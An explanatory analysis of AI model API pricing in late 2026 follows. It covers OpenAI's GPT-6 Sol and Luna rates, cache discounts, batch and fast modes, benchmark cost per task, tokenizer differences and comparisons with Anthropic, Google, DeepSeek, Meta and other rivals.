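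OpenAI counts cached tokens as input, so an agent can cross the limit even if nearly all of its history is in the cache. For example, a GPT-6 Sol step that adds 5,000 tokens and generates 1,000 costs about 7.6 cents if 265,000 tokens are already cached, but 15 cents if 275,000 are. Every later step then costs at least 15 cents unless the software shortens the history. Many agents do this by replacing old messages with a summary, but OpenAI charges to write the summary to the cache because it doesn't match the stored text.

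OpenAI's rate card for business customers on token-based contracts waives the long-context rates for anyone who signs in to Codex, its coding agent, with a ChatGPT account. It also excludes cache writes from Codex charges. If the 100,000 new tokens in the agent run count as ordinary input rather than cache writes, the run costs $1.20 on GPT-6 Sol. Customers who connect Codex through an API key pay API prices, including the long-context rates.

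### Batch, flex, fast mode and regional processing

OpenAI offers two ways to pay half price. With batch processing, a customer submits a large set of requests and gets the results back, usually within a day. With flex processing, the customer sends requests one at a time and accepts slower answers and occasional refusals when the servers are busy. Flex suits agents better because each step an agent takes depends on the previous one.

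Both discounts also apply to cached input. At half price, it costs $0.10 per million tokens on GPT-6 Sol, 95% below the standard input rate. On flex, the agent run costs about $0.63 on GPT-6 Sol and just over $0.03 on GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI is phasing out flex. Its price list of 21 November still included flex for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, but OpenAI has said that it won't add flex to new models, and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't have it. OpenAI now discounts background requests instead, by 30% for completion within two hours and 40% within eight. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.06/$0.30 with the eight-hour option. Batch is the only remaining way to get GPT-6.2 Sol at half price.

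Fast mode, by contrast, doubles the standard rate. GPT-6 Sol in fast mode costs $4/$20, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed just before the launch. GPT-6 Luna in fast mode costs $0.20/$1.00, less than GPT-5.6 Luna's standard $0.20/$1.20. The September price cut therefore let customers of either model switch from GPT-5.6 at standard speed to GPT-6 in fast mode without paying more per token.

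OpenAI also sells an Ultrafast mode, but it had not listed one for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna by late November. It added the mode to GPT-6.1 Sol in October at six times the standard rate, or $12/$60, which made that model cost more in Ultrafast mode than Astra does at standard speed. For GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI charges three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027.

The 10% regional surcharge covers models that OpenAI released on or after 5 March 2026, which includes all four in the price table. OpenAI adds the same percentage for access through FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. With one of these surcharges, the agent run on GPT-6 Sol costs about $1.38. Neither surcharge changes the percentage saved by moving from GPT-5.6, because OpenAI applies both to both generations.

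Charges for tools do reduce that percentage. OpenAI charged $10 per 1,000 web searches both in August and after the September launch, plus the charge for tokens in the search results. One search costs as much as 100,000 input tokens on GPT-6 Luna. For a request with 10,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and one search, the token charge falls by 53% from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna, but the total falls by only 13%, from 1.32 cents to 1.15 cents.

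### GPT-6.1 Sol's larger cache discount

OpenAI cut the cost of agent work again one week after the launch, without changing the headline price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* announced a cached input rate of $0.10 per million tokens, 95% below the ordinary input rate. GPT-6 Sol's discount is 90%, so the new rate halves the price of cached input.

GPT-6.1 Sol charges less than GPT-6 Sol for cached input but the same for fresh input ($2), output ($10) and cache writes ($2.50), so a customer who sends only fresh prompts saves nothing. The agent run costs $1.05, which is 20 cents (16%) less than on GPT-6 Sol. The cost of the 80-step run falls 24%, from $3.28 to $2.49.

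*GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) calls the change an additional price cut and describes the new model's overall price for agent work as slightly lower. It also reports that GPT-6.1 Sol used 10–30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol. In the 40-step run, the saving on cached input would pay for up to a third more output, so GPT-6.1 Sol would still be cheaper, but only slightly if it used 30% more.

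OpenAI has kept the 95% discount for its newer Sol, Terra and Astra models. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same rates as GPT-6.1 Sol, so the example run still costs $1.05. GPT-6 Luna's discount is still 90%, and raising it to 95% would save one cent on the run.

### Cache hit rates

The discount applies only to prompt tokens that OpenAI finds in its cache. The cache hit rate is the share of prompt tokens found there. At the September launch, OpenAI said that improved caching would raise hit rates by default, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*.

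A higher cache hit rate could save almost as much as a price cut. Suppose a customer sends 10 million input tokens to GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI writes to the cache whatever it doesn't find there. The input costs $6.60 at a hit rate of 80% and $4.30 at 90%, which is 35% less. These hit rates are hypothetical, but going from 80% to 90% halves the share of tokens that need fresh processing, and GitHub reported a slightly larger reduction in that share across its own traffic.

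If the hit rate rose only on GPT-6, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol would save more than half on input. In this example, the bill would fall from $13.20 to $4.30, a saving of 67%. If the hit rate rose equally on GPT-5.6, switching would save 50%. In either case, customers with well-designed agents have less to gain from a higher hit rate. In the 40-step run, 95% of the input already comes from the cache, and the remaining 5% is new text.

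The cache hit rate depends largely on the customer's software. A timestamp at the top of a prompt prevents any match after it, as does rewriting earlier messages or reordering tool descriptions. Changing the reasoning effort in the main settings can also alter OpenAI's hidden instructions at the start of the prompt and cause a miss. On GPT-6 models, developers can avoid this by adding the change as a new item at the end of the conversation.

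Upgrading to GPT-6.2 Sol can also make repeated instructions more expensive. From that generation on, OpenAI places text from the API's separate "instructions" field after the rest of the prompt, where it can't be cached, and charges the full input rate for it on every request. Repeating 10,000 tokens of instructions across 1,000 requests therefore costs $20. Moving them to the first message reduces the cost to about $1 once they are cached.

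Customers can check OpenAI's claim on their own traffic. OpenAI added a dashboard of cache hit rates in August. It also has a diagnostic tool that shows why a request missed the cache, which became generally available two weeks before the GPT-6 Sol launch.

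## Cost per task compared with GPT-5.6

Halving Sol's token price almost halved the cost per task. In tests by Artificial Analysis at max effort, the average task cost $1.99 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.05 on GPT-6 Sol, a fall of 47%. A week later, GPT-6.1 Sol cut this to $0.72 at the same list price. There is less evidence on Luna, but it also suggests a large saving.

### What the figure measures

The tests make up the firm's Intelligence Index, which in late September combined ten sets of tasks. Several sets consist of long tasks for agents. In AA-Briefcase, a model works on parts of a multi-week business project with thousands of source files and can take up to 500 turns per task. AutomationBench-AA tests workflows in simulated office software such as Gmail and Salesforce, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests technical jobs on the command line. Other sets, such as Humanity's Last Exam, consist of single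 questions.

For each set, the firm adds up the charges for fresh input, cached input, cache writes, reasoning and answers, and divides the total by the number of tasks. It then combines the sets using the same weights as for the score, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* explains:

cost per task = sum over all sets of (weight × total charge for the set ÷ number of tasks in the set)

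The weights have a large effect because the sets differ so much in size. If an index gave equal weight to a set of 100 projects costing $4 each and a set of 3,000 quiz questions costing one cent each, the weighted cost per task would be about $2.00, but dividing the total bill by the 3,100 tasks would give 14 cents. GPT-6 Sol's $1.05 therefore mostly reflects long agent jobs, and a customer who sends short questions will pay far less.

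According to its methodology page, Artificial Analysis takes token counts from each provider's API where available. To account for caching, it uses live measurements of how often the provider typically finds that model's prompt text in its cache, rather than the hit rate on the day of the test. This is closer to what customers pay, but it means that a model's cost per task can fall because the provider's caching improved, even if the model hasn't changed.

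The firm tests each reasoning effort setting separately. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives these results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Effort | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 34 | $0.26 | 4,000 |
| medium | 39 | $0.50 | 8,000 |
| high | 42 | $0.81 | 13,000 |
| xhigh | 44 | $1.18 | 20,000 |
| max | 47 | $1.99 | 29,000 |

Going from low to max raised the score by 13 points and the cost almost eightfold. The last step, from xhigh to max, added three points to the score and 81 cents to the cost per task.

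At $20 per million tokens, the 29,000 output tokens at max effort cost $0.58, or 29% of the total. Output also makes up about 30% of the total at the other effort settings, so input costs must rise with effort at about the same rate as output costs. This is probably because a model takes more steps at higher effort and so rereads more of its history.

### How much came from price and how much from token use

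The same page lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4/$20, with cached input at $0.40, so the $1.99 already includes the August discount. The comparison with GPT-6 Sol therefore measures only the September cut.

| At max effort | Token price | Cached input | Score | Cost per task | Change from GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 | $0.40 | 47 | $1.99 | |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | $0.20 | 48 | $1.05 | −47% |
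| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | $0.10 | 52 | $0.72 | −64% |

Because OpenAI halved every Sol rate, it is easy to separate the effect of price from the effect of token use:

cost ratio = price ratio × token-use ratio

$1.05 ÷ $1.99 = 0.53 = 0.50 × 1.06

Token use here is weighted by price, so one output token counts as much as five fresh input tokens or 50 cached ones. By this measure, GPT-6 Sol used about 6% more than its predecessor. With unchanged token use, it would have cost just under $1.00 per task, so the extra tokens reduced a saving of nearly a dollar by about five cents.

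The 6% could come from longer answers, more steps or a lower cache hit rate. If it all came from output, and output made up 29% of the cost as on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol would have generated about 19% more output tokens.

The saving is larger when compared with the regular price of $5/$30. The tokens that cost $1.99 would cost about $2.63 at those rates, making GPT-6 Sol 60% cheaper per task and GPT-6.1 Sol 73% cheaper.

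GPT-6 Sol costs less per task than GPT-5.6 Sol and has about the same overall ability. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), a blog post published the day after the launch, noted the one-point gain in the composite score and called the release a price cut dressed as a model launch. That is a fair summary of the composite score, but results changed substantially on one of its components, AA-Omniscience. This test of factual knowledge also measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis (2026) put this hallucination rate at 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort and 60% for GPT-6 Sol.

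That improvement could account for the whole one-point gain. Hallucination made up 4% of the index in June and 5% in October. If its September weight was in that range, a fall of 32 percentage points would add between 1.3 and 1.6 points to the score. In that case, GPT-6 Sol's results on everything else must have been roughly unchanged on average.

A customer with a fixed budget gains more from the switch. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.18 per task at xhigh effort and scored 44. GPT-6 Sol at max effort costs 13 cents less and scores four points higher.

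### Why GPT-6.1 Sol costs 31% less than GPT-6 Sol

GPT-6.1 Sol used 10–30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol at the same price per output token, but its cost per task fell from $1.05 to $0.72 and its score rose by four points.

The obvious explanation is the larger discount on cached input, which halved its price. To save 33 cents by itself, cached input would have to account for 66 cents of GPT-6 Sol's $1.05, or about 63%. The share was 32% in the earlier example of a 40-step agent run and 48% in the 80-step version. Some of the index's tasks allow several hundred turns, so 63% can't be ruled out.

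The extra output makes the explanation much less likely. Suppose output was again 29% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. Generating 10% more output would add about three cents per task, so cached input would have to be 69% of the cost to produce the same total. Output and cached input would then make up 98% of the cost, leaving only 2% for writing text to the cache, which costs 12.5 times as much per token as reading it back. With 30% more output, the required shares add up to more than 100%.

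This calculation infers GPT-6 Sol's cost breakdown from its predecessor's, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, it suggests that something besides the discount also lowered the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol may have finished its tasks in fewer steps, or more of the model's prompts may have been in OpenAI's cache.

There is some indirect evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol takes fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol. On GDPval-AA, a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task at max effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. If GPT-6.1 Sol works more like Astra, it would reread much less text.

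Customers can count on the saving that comes from the price list, which was 16% in the 40-step example. They get the rest only if GPT-6.1 Sol also takes fewer steps, or gets more cache hits, on their own work.

GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't always perform best at max effort. On the Coding Agent Index, a separate benchmark that runs models inside coding software such as OpenAI's Codex, it scored three points higher at xhigh than at max.

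### GPT-6 Luna

GPT-5.6 Luna's results give a rough estimate of GPT-6 Luna's cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21 per task at max effort in July, at its launch price of $1/$6. The same tokens would have cost $0.042 after the 80% price cut at the end of that month, and would cost about $0.02 at GPT-6 Luna's rates. Both models probably cost more per task on the September version of Artificial Analysis' index, which has harder tasks.

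Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists GPT-5.6 Luna at one cent per task at low effort. Halving that would save half a cent per task, which matters only at high volume. A firm running a million such tasks a month would save very roughly $5,000 a month.

Many customers may do better to spend the savings from the lower price on a higher effort setting. On the version of the index in use in early September, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34 at low effort, 39 at medium, 47 at high, 50 at xhigh and 52 at max. The largest gain, eight points, came between medium and high. If GPT-6 Luna responds similarly to effort, a customer could move up a setting and still pay about as much as before, as long as the higher setting no more than doubles token use.

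OpenAI says GPT-6 Luna cut the cost per task on AutomationBench by 58% at high effort, Pogorelec reported at the launch. Lower prices alone would save that much only on a job that was almost entirely output, and office workflows involve a lot of input. If output made up 29% to 50% of the old bill, the price cut alone would save 52% to 54%. To reach 58%, GPT-6 Luna must also have used about 8–12% fewer tokens, weighted by price.

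Digital Matters reported that GPT-6 Luna scored two points below GPT-5.6 Luna on the Coding Agent Index in Artificial Analysis' launch-day tests. Luna's agentic coding therefore appears to be an exception to Franzen's report that both GPT-6 models improved on benchmarks.

A drop of that size has little effect on cost. If a model completes 45% of its coding tasks, losing two percentage points raises the average number of attempts per success from 2.22 to 2.33. That adds about 5% to the cost of each success, far less than the price cut saves. The drop matters more to a customer who can't easily spot failed attempts, because each undetected mistake could cost far more than the tokens.

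### OpenAI's claims about coding and factuality

OpenAI said at launch that GPT-6 Sol did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCode and matched a much more expensive rival, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*. FrontierCode is a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It gives a model real programming tasks and tests whether the project's maintainer would accept the change.

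Artificial Analysis (2026) added the benchmark's newer version, FrontierCode 2.0, to its index in October, with a weight of 15%. The firm runs each of version 2.0's 132 tasks three times and grades the code with automated tests and a language model that follows a marking scheme. Code that fails any essential check scores zero, even if the rest is good. OpenAI published its claim a month before the firm adopted version 2.0, so results on that version can't directly confirm it.

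On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55 and Astra scored 62 in early September. At the end of the month, GPT-6.1 Sol at max effort was two points below Astra and three above GPT-6 Sol. If the index didn't change in between, GPT-6 Sol scored about 57, two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. This modest gain partially supports OpenAI's claim that coding improved.

Results also vary between coding benchmarks. On DeepSWE, one of the three tests in the Coding Agent Index, even Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol (68% versus 72%).

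The evidence for cheaper coding is stronger for GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol at xhigh effort scored one point above Astra for less than 15% of Astra's cost. Astra cost $7.09 per coding task at max effort, so GPT-6.1 Sol cost under $1.07. Astra's cost was also about 15% higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol at about $6.20. On these figures, GPT-6.1 Sol cost over 80% less per coding task than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored about eight points higher, though part of the saving comes from using xhigh instead of max.

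OpenAI tested its models' factuality internally, using real conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, with identifying details removed. It reported that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor, and that GPT-6 Luna at higher effort levels matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost.

Real conversations are a good source of test questions, but choosing conversations with flagged mistakes may favour newer models. If many of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 models, the test contains questions that those models already got wrong. A new model that made different errors at the same overall rate would look better on it. AA-Omniscience doesn't have this problem, and the lower hallucination rate on it also points to a real improvement in Sol.

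Lower token prices account for only part of the "hundredth of the cost". GPT-6 Luna's input and output rates are both one-fortieth of GPT-5.6 Sol's September rates, so Luna would have to use 60% fewer tokens than Sol to cost one-hundredth as much.

That would be surprising for a small model at a high effort setting, unless GPT-5.6 Sol was also at a high setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost on the Intelligence Index varied almost eightfold with effort, so the choice of setting could easily explain the difference. A customer comparing Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol at low or medium effort should expect a smaller but still very large saving.

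### Comparing figures from different index versions

GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task at max effort in July, and GPT-6 Sol costs $1.05, but these figures don't show whether the price cut saved money. They come from different versions of the Intelligence Index, with different tasks, and the July figure used the launch price of $5/$30.

The table shows the score and, where available, the cost per task of three models at max effort.

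| Index version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, July | 59, $1.04 | not yet released | 51, $0.21 |
| 4.1.1, early September | 61 | 61, $1.67 | 52 |
| 4.3, from 7 September | 47, $1.99 | 53, $3.26 | 38 |

The effect of the tasks is clearest for Astra, because its token price stayed the same. Astra cost $1.67 per task at release, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, and $3.26 a few days later on the new version, a 95% increase. Its score fell by eight points.

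Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September that it was adding AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, and removing a set of science questions that had become too easy. On 7 September it replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA and moved to a newer version of Terminal-Bench. The longer agent tasks used more tokens, which raised costs, and the harder tasks lowered scores.

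No single conversion factor makes the old and new figures comparable. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task, including $0.45 for 15,000 output tokens. At the September rates of $4/$20, the same task would have cost about $0.77. A new task on GPT-5.6 Sol costs about 2.6 times that, while Astra's cost per task only about doubled.

The method may have changed as well. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, it described dividing the total cost by the number of tasks and did not mention weights. That description may have been simplified, since the firm was using the weighted average by early September, before it replaced version 4.1.1.

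Smaller updates can also change the scores. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38 on version 4.3 and 37 on version 4.3.2, a difference as large as that between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. The Coding Agent Index changed much more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80 on it in July and 55 in September.

The October version again raised the scores of unchanged models, with GPT-6.1 Sol going from 52 to 55 and Astra from 53 to 57. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's 57 at about 15% of its cost per task. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol had cost 22% as much as Astra. The drop from 22% to 15% doesn't establish that the newer Sol is a third cheaper per task, because the tasks changed in between and may have raised Astra's cost by more than Sol's.

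## Sonnet-class pricing and the token prices of rival models

GPT-6 Sol costs the same per token as Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model from Anthropic. But the same text costs more on Sonnet 5, because Anthropic's newer models split it into about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens. GPT-6 Luna launched with one of the lowest token prices on the market, although a few rivals were cheaper for some jobs.

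### What "Sonnet-class" means

The summary of Franzen's launch report describes GPT-6 Sol as having "Sonnet-class token pricing", and the article specifies that Sol's $2/$10 price equals that of Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's main tiers, from cheapest to most expensive, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Anthropic also uses "Sonnet-class" to describe a level of ability, but Franzen's phrase refers only to price.

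Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 at an introductory price of $2/$10 and planned to raise it to $3/$15 on 1 September. On 10 August, it cancelled the increase and made the lower price permanent, according to a note added to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*. If the increase had gone ahead, GPT-6 Sol would have launched at a price a third below Sonnet 5's.

The previous model, Sonnet 4.6, cost $3/$15, the same as Sonnet 4 before it. "Sonnet-class" would therefore have meant a price 50% higher in early June than in September.

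Anthropic's one-third price cut saved customers less than a third because Sonnet 5 came with a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Anthropic warned that the new tokenizer would produce about 30% more tokens from the same text. At that rate, input that cost $3 on Sonnet 4.6 would cost $2.60 on Sonnet 5, a saving of 13%. Willison (2026) compared the two models on several documents and found 42% more tokens for the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which reduces the saving to about 5%. A large Python file produced 27% more tokens. The Mandarin version of the declaration produced only 1% more, so a customer working in Chinese got nearly the full price cut.

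### Cache terms and long prompts

Equal token prices lead to equal bills only if the two companies also charge the same for cached text, count about the same number of tokens in a given text, and have models that use similar numbers of tokens to finish a task. Price lists and token counts are enough to check the first two conditions. The third depends on how much each model reasons and how many steps it takes, so checking it requires tests on whole tasks.

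At the September launch, cached input cost $0.20 per million tokens on both models, and an ordinary cache write cost $2.50. Both companies also halve their prices for batch work, add 10% for processing restricted to the US, and charge $10 per 1,000 web searches.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how long they keep the stored text. OpenAI keeps it for at least 30 minutes at the ordinary write rate. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes at that rate, or for an hour at $4 per million tokens, according to the early-October version of Anthropic's *Pricing*. If an employee asks three questions about a 50,000-token handbook, 20 minutes apart, the handbook costs 14.5 cents on GPT-6 Sol and 22 cents on Sonnet 5 with the one-hour option, even if its token count is the same on both models. The difference in storage time wouldn't affect an agent that sends a new request every few seconds.

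Anthropic has a price advantage on long prompts because it charges Sonnet 5's ordinary rates on prompts of up to a million tokens, while OpenAI doubles the input rate once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. A 300,000-token prompt costs $1.20 in input charges on GPT-6 Sol and $0.60 on Sonnet 5, if the same text comes to the same number of tokens on both models.

Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September (Anthropic, 2026). On 29 September, OpenAI halved the price of cached input to $0.10 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On 4 October, Anthropic still charged $0.20 for cached input with Sonnet 5.5, but by 13 November Anthropic's *Pricing* listed it at $0.10. The two companies' current mid-priced models therefore again have the same rates for input, output, cached input and ordinary cache writes.

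### The same text, counted by two tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into fragments, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually a single token, while rarer ones take several. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), a study of tokenizers, reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens on Claude and five on Gemini or Grok. The study concludes that token counts vary too much between models and types of text to serve as a common unit.

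OpenAI's o200k tokenizer is public, so anyone can count tokens with it. OpenAI had not confirmed that GPT-6 uses it, but Willison quotes an experiment by William Liu in which GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and five other recent OpenAI models gave identical token counts on all 31 test texts. The token counts for the older models therefore very probably apply to Sol and Luna too.

Two independent measurements compare o200k with Anthropic's newer tokenizer. Playcode (2026), a company that resells access to many models, counted the tokens in 16 files, including prose, web pages and computer code. It also sent paid requests to several models, and the billed token counts matched its predictions. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) used about 2,000 English news sentences and professional translations of them. The table applies the token-count ratios from both to Sonnet 5's price. Its last column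 gives Sonnet 5's price for the amount of text that makes up a million tokens on GPT-6 Sol, where it costs $2/$10.

| Text | Measured by | Claude tokens per OpenAI token | Sonnet 5's equivalent price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Playcode | 1.36 | $2.72/$13.60 |
| English prose | Playcode | 1.40 | $2.80/$14.00 |
| Python code | Playcode | 1.50 | $3.00/$15.00 |
| English news | Serval | 1.62 | $3.24/$16.20 |
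| TypeScript code | Playcode | 1.73 | $3.46/$17.30 |
| French news | Serval | 1.73 | $3.46/$17.30 |

Playcode puts the ratio at 1.50 for a typical coding request, which gives Sonnet 5 an equivalent price of $3/$15, the same as Sonnet 4.6's list price. Anthropic would have to charge about $1.33/$6.67 for Sonnet 5 to match GPT-6 Sol's cost on such a request.

At the same ratio, the earlier sample request, which uses 100,000 input and 20,000 output tokens on GPT-6 Sol, would use 150,000 and 30,000 on Sonnet 5. The request costs $0.40 on Sol and $0.60 on Sonnet 5. This assumes that both models write answers of the same length and do the same amount of reasoning, which is unlikely.

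The two measurements give different ratios for English, 1.40 and 1.62. Playcode's figure comes from a single passage of about 2,100 characters, so Serval's is safer to use for news. Serval's counts on a second set of 1,000 English sentences give a ratio of 1.59. News also contains many names, which may split into more tokens than ordinary words do.

A third comparison, Bianconi's *Stop comparing price per million tokens*, found a much larger gap for requests containing many tool definitions, which tell a model what software functions it can call. These requests cost 5.3 times as much on Claude Opus 4.7 as on GPT-5.4, although list prices were only twice as high, which implies that they used about 2.65 times as many tokens on Claude. Playcode found a ratio of around 1.4 for similar material counted as plain text. Part of the difference probably comes from instructions that Anthropic adds to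 any request with tools, which take up several hundred tokens on some models. Customers whose agents use many tools would benefit from measuring their own requests.

The large gap is specific to Anthropic. On Serval's 1,000 English sentences, the tokenizers of Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek, Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral all came within 4% of OpenAI's count. Playcode found that Google's Gemini models used about 9% more tokens than OpenAI's on a typical coding request, and xAI's Grok 4.5 about 3% more. List prices are therefore a reasonable guide to what most rivals charge for the same English text, but they are less reliable in other languages. On the French sentences, Qwen3's tokenizer produced 19% more tokens than OpenAI's, and DeepSeek's 13% more.

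Anthropic keeps some of its price advantage on long prompts despite the extra tokens. At Playcode's ratio of 1.50, text that OpenAI counts as 270,000 tokens costs $0.54 to send to GPT-6 Sol and $0.81 to send to Sonnet 5. At 300,000 OpenAI tokens, Sol costs $1.20 and Sonnet 5 costs $0.90. Sonnet 5 is cheaper for input above OpenAI's limit whenever the ratio is below two.

### Sol's rivals on 22 September

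The table combines Franzen's list with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own prices. The last column shows what the sample request would cost if its token count were the same for every model.

| Model | Company | Price | Conditions | Sample request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2/$10 | $4/$15 above 272,000 prompt tokens | $0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $2/$10 | same price at any prompt length | $0.40 |
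| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4/$20 | same price at any prompt length | $0.80 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $2/$6 | $4/$12 above 200,000 prompt tokens | $0.32 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | $2/$6 | | $0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | $0.75/$3.75 | time-limited; $1.50/$7.50 from 1 January 2027 | $0.15 |

GPT-6 Sol was far from the cheapest model in this group. Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8-Max had the same input price as Sol and a 40% lower output price, so they were cheaper mainly on jobs with long answers or a lot of reasoning. But Grok's higher rates for long prompts started at a shorter length than Sol's, so Sol was cheaper than Grok for both input and output on prompts between 200,000 and 272,000 tokens.

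Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 62.5% less than Sol on both rates. After Google's planned price increase in January, it will be 25% cheaper than Sol. A firm choosing a model for a two-year project should probably use the January price in its comparison.

GPT-6 Sol's token price is half that of Opus 5.5, but Sol costs about a third as much for the same coding text because Opus 5.5 also uses Anthropic's newer tokenizer, which produces more tokens. Caching narrows the gap because Anthropic discounts cached input on Opus 5.5 by 95%, to $0.20, the same rate as on GPT-6 Sol. The earlier 40-step agent run costs $1.25 on GPT-6 Sol and $2.10 on Opus 5.5 at equal token counts, or about $3.15 on Opus if it counts 1.5 times as many tokens.

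### Luna's rivals on 22 September

| Model | Company | Price | Conditions | Sample request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10/$0.50 | $0.20/$0.75 above 272,000 prompt tokens | 2.0 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | $1/$5 | | 20 cents |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor | Meta | $0.10/$0.20 | Meta may use the customer's data | 1.4 cents |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | $0.14/$0.28 | | 1.96 cents |
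| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | $0.15/$0.60 | nights, weekends and parts of weekdays in China | 2.7 cents |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | DeepSeek | $0.30/$1.20 | most office hours in China | 5.4 cents |

Anthropic had no competitor near Luna's price in September. Haiku 4.5 cost ten times as much for input and for output.

Meta's Contributor rate for Muse Spark was the cheapest in Franzen's list, but Meta marks that version as "Used to improve our products." Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, explains that Contributor customers give Meta the right to train future models on their data. A law firm could hardly send client contracts on those terms. For such a customer, the relevant price is the $1.25/$4.25 Meta charges for the version without that condition, which is 12.5 times Luna's input rate and 8.5 times its output rate.

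Tunguz thought no other model provider offered such an explicit trade on its API, though OpenAI's September price list halves the token rates for customised versions of o4-mini, an older model, if the customer shares data. The list has no such offer for GPT-6 Luna.

Contributor customers also have a much lower limit on requests. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, a guide from a company whose software connects developers to many models, lists 100 requests a minute, compared with 3,000 at Meta's standard price. Processing a million documents, one per request, would take about a week at the Contributor limit and under six hours at the standard one. The discount has no end date, so it suits customers who can wait and whose data is public, such as a researcher sorting old newspaper articles.

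DeepSeek charges more during peak hours, which its *Models & Pricing* defines as 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday, or 9 am to noon and 2 pm to 6 pm in Beijing. These hours make up about a fifth of the week. A normal office day in New York is entirely off-peak. TechNode (2026) reported the same two-to-one ratio between peak and off-peak prices when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September.

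Luna is cheaper than DeepSeek's model for ordinary input and output, but caching can make DeepSeek's model cheaper overall. DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million tokens of cached input off-peak, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026). Luna's rate is $0.01, and Meta's Contributor rate is $0.002. Neither DeepSeek nor Meta lists a separate charge for cache writes, so the calculation below uses their ordinary input rates for newly stored text. It covers the same 40-step agent run, with 2 million cached tokens, 100,000 new ones and 60,000 tokens of output.

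| Model | Agent run |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor | 2.6 cents |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 5.7 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.25 cents |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | 11.4 cents |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.5 cents |

DeepSeek's off-peak price is about 9% below Luna's for this run. That figure depends on both models taking the same steps and reading the same share of the text from the cache. A small difference in either could make Luna cheaper again.

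### Why adding input and output prices can mislead

Franzen ranked the models by the sum of their input and output prices. By this measure, Luna costs $0.60 and MiMo-V2.6-Flash costs $0.42, so Luna appears 43% more expensive. The sum is the price of a million input tokens plus a million output tokens, but most jobs use far more input than output.

Luna has the lower input price and MiMo has the lower output price, so the cheaper model depends on the mix. Let r be the number of input tokens for every output token. Without caching, the cost per million output tokens, including the input that goes with them, is:

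Luna: 0.10r + 0.50

MiMo: 0.14r + 0.28

Luna costs 4 cents less per million input tokens but 22 cents more per million output tokens. If r is the number of input tokens per output token, Luna is cheaper when 0.10r + 0.50 < 0.14r + 0.28, which simplifies to r > 5.5.

| Input tokens per output token | Luna | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 | $0.42 | MiMo, by 30% |
| 5.5 | $1.05 | $1.05 | equal |
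| 20 | $2.50 | $3.08 | Luna, by 19% |
| 35 | $4.00 | $5.18 | Luna, by 23% |

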